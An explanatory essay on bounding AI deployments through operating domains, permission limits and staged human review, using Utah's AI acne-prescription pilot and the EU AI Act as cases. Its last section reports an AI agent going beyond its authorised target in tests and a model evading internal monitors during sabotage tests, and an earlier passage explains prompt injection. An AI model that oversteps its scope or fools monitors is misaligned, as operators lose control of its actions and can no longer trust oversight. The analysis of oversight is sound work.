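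*Assured autonomy* (2025) raises a further objection about rare failures. Generative models learn to produce likely continuations of patterns in their training data, and this training does not force them to obey hard constraints or cope with unusual conditions. If engineers cannot model, bound and monitor the rare failures, giving such a model control increases the risk of catastrophe. The paper quotes the robotics researcher Missy Cummings, who considers generative AI "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems".

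### A domain for each deployment

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) accepts that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use, because there are too many applications and each has its own risks. It proposes defining an operational design domain (ODD) and carrying out a risk assessment for each application. Aviation authorities already work this way. They certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

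Setting operating limits works best when the application accepts a narrow range of text. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes a system that reads an account of someone flipping a coin and works out which side ends up on top. An account with more flips than the specification allows is outside the domain, and a simple program could detect this by counting the flips. The same work mentions a chatbot for repairing internet connections that receives a cake recipe. The recipe is clearly outside the domain, but a customer's question about whether a faulty connection entitles them to a refund is harder to classify.

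Khlaaf offers a checklist with five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at risk. Assessors work through the combinations and record the hazards they find. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data under-represent some groups. The checklist's 17 areas of application and 19 protected characteristics alone make 323 pairs, so choosing the application first saves much work. But most of the entries are categories without measurable limits, so assessors would still have to turn the results into rules that a runtime monitor could check.

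Permissions can supply some of those rules for agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes an ODD that covers what an agent may do as well as what it physically can do. A robot might be able to get through a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy might bar it from being there at certain hours. In the proposed design, a separate layer compares each plan with the ODD. It passes a valid plan unchanged and reduces an invalid one to the part the ODD allows. The check is deterministic because verdicts that varied by chance would be hard to audit.

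A rule about visiting hours is as easy to check as a speed limit, but it is less useful for prediction. A car maker limits speed because the car drives worse above the limit, whereas an agent with permission to issue refunds may be no better than one without permission at choosing who should get them.

### Ways to limit a deployment

Operators can limit the conditions in which people use a system or the damage that a wrong output can do. Limits on conditions help operators forecast how the system will behave, because they fix the range of cases to which a test result applies. If the forecast is wrong, limits on damage still protect people.

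| Measure | Does it define conditions of use? | Does it restrict consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose and instructions | Yes, but users can ignore them | No |
| Filter that refuses some inputs | Yes, where it recognises them | Only by preventing an output |
| Restricted data | Partly, by narrowing what the model reads | Partly, by limiting what it can leak or damage |
| Restricted tools | No | Yes |
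| Closed list of permitted actions | No | Yes |
| Human review before an action | No | Yes, if the reviewer notices the error |
| Human review after an action | No, but it provides evidence for changing them | Only by stopping further errors |

A filter is a runtime monitor for text. It is often a learned model too, so strange wording may defeat both the filter and the model it protects. Attackers can also search for gaps. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 99.79% of such attacks failed against GPT-6 Astra in automated tests, up from 96.23% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt has an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. By contrast, an agent that has no payment tool and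 no other way to move money cannot make a payment, whatever instructions it reads.

Limits on consequences therefore address part of the objection in *Assured autonomy*. A closed list of actions limits how much harm a single choice can do, even if nobody can bound how often the model chooses badly. This helps only if every action on the list would be tolerable as a mistake. For example, a list containing only "brake" and "accelerate" is closed, but either action could kill someone if taken at the wrong moment.

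### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot program in Utah combines most of these measures. Bruce (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that the state has allowed the start-up Nolla Health to use AI to write initial prescriptions for acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The software scores the severity of the acne, chooses a treatment and can send the prescription to a pharmacy.

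According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, who have organ impairment or another reason to avoid the drugs, or whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. These exclusions define the conditions of use, and the list of permitted drugs limits the consequences of a mistake. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the list contains eight medicines, all applied to the skin. The AI may not prescribe pills, hormonal treatments or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. Nolla's chief executive describes the most likely side effects as redness, dryness and peeling.

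Some exclusions are harder to enforce than others. An identity check can establish a patient's age, but the system has to rely on the patient's word about pregnancy. The software itself scores severity, so if it underrates a severe case, it will also fail to exclude the patient. A rash that only looks like acne poses the same problem, because the software also has to recognise acne. The short drug list limits the harm from the cream in these cases, but treatment for a more serious condition could still be delayed.

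Human review loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians with Utah licences must independently approve every prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a human.

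To advance, Nolla must reach the required number of patients, have 95% agreement with the physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The state also requires that the system has not missed any case it should have blocked. After a severe adverse event, the company must report to regulators within 24 hours and fall back to full human review.

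Utah has set stricter tests for Legion Health than for Nolla, although Legion's AI only renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Starting a treatment calls for more judgement than renewing one, so Nolla's lower threshold makes sense only because its creams can do little harm.

### What 100 or 500 error-free cases can show

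Suppose that the AI makes an error in a share *p* of cases, independently from one case to the next. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of seeing no error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
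|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 61% |

Even if the model made no errors in the first stage, its true error rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 in 34. After 500 cases without an error, it could still be as high as about 1 in 167, which would mean about 60 wrong prescriptions per 10,000 patients. That rate may be acceptable for creams that cause dry skin, but a drug that can kill would need far more than 500 test cases.

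A perfect record is also unlikely if every disagreement with a physician counts as an error. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in the company's internal tests. At a disagreement rate of 4%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is less than 2%. The state's threshold allows up to five disagreements in 100 cases. A system with a true disagreement rate of 4% would meet it about 79% of the time, and one with a rate of 8% about 18% of the time.

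Not every disagreement between a physician and the AI is an error by the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes early results from Doctronic, another company whose AI renews prescriptions. In 91% of cases, the first physician to review the AI's recommendation to renew agreed with it. In 97% of cases, the first physician or a second one found the renewal appropriate. The AI's apparent failure rate is 9% or 3%, depending on how many physicians can approve its recommendation. Nolla's first stage is stricter because both physicians must approve.

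The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that the software stays the same. Utah originally let Doctronic advance after 250 prescriptions in total, so it could have advanced on a good record with common drugs and little evidence about rare ones. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines. If Nolla's first 500 patients were spread evenly over its eight medicines, each medicine would have about 62 cases, and even a perfect record would not rule out an error rate of almost 5% for each.

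The company also tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. A 1-in-1,000 error should appear about ten times in that many cases, if they resemble real patients using their own phones and giving incomplete answers. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to admit patients from the age of 13, but neither the tests nor the pilot can show how well the system works for teenagers unless they include some. Discussing Doctronic's pilot, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned in TechTarget that once people have accepted an AI tool, its vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it received at first.

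Sampling in the third stage is better at finding common errors than rare ones. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong, a random 10% sample will miss all five about 59% of the time. If the same error rate continues for three months, the chance of missing every error falls to about 21%. Reports of side effects will reveal some of the errors that sampling misses, but a patient who receives a useless cream may stop using it without reporting a problem.

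### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also ties limits to a system's use rather than to a model's full range of abilities. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is generally the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

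Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of the intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable behaviour. For an acne app, it might include a parent scanning a 15-year-old's face through an adult's account. Some of a maker's duties therefore extend beyond the ODD, even though its claims about the system do not.

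Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, including documenting the tasks they intend a model to perform. If another company gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This resembles Khlaaf's solution, since whoever creates the deployment has to define and assess it.

An intended purpose is still much less precise than an ODD. "Ranking applicants for warehouse jobs" does not specify which languages, career histories or formats the system can handle. The Act partly fills this gap by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to state its expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it. But it does not require a measurable range for every condition, which car makers are expected to give under ISO 34503.

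Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Whether agents stay within authorised tasks

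An operator can also set limits by specifying an agent's authorised task, for example by naming the files it may change or the computers it may test for security flaws. When the agent has the means to go further, these limits work only if it stays within them.

After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. A model that cannot succeed within its scope has a reason to exceed it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did so 0% of the time.

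This is a large improvement on a failure that OpenAI already knew about, but it is weaker evidence about other failures. The calculation for Nolla's patients also applies here: a system that shows no failures in *n* trials could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/*n*. Six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI revised it to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

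OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on what the monitor detects. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from behaviour that is harder to see, although Astra also did better on the separate tests of staying within its scope.

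OpenAI says that releasing Astra required stronger protections against unauthorised actions. In addition to relying on the model to avoid such actions, OpenAI now monitors all of its external work that involves tools. Within the company, the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work.

An operator can give an agent access only to the systems its task requires. This limits the harm the agent can do, even if the operator cannot predict its behaviour, as long as the barriers around other systems hold. Those barriers are less certain to hold against Astra. OpenAI found that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.
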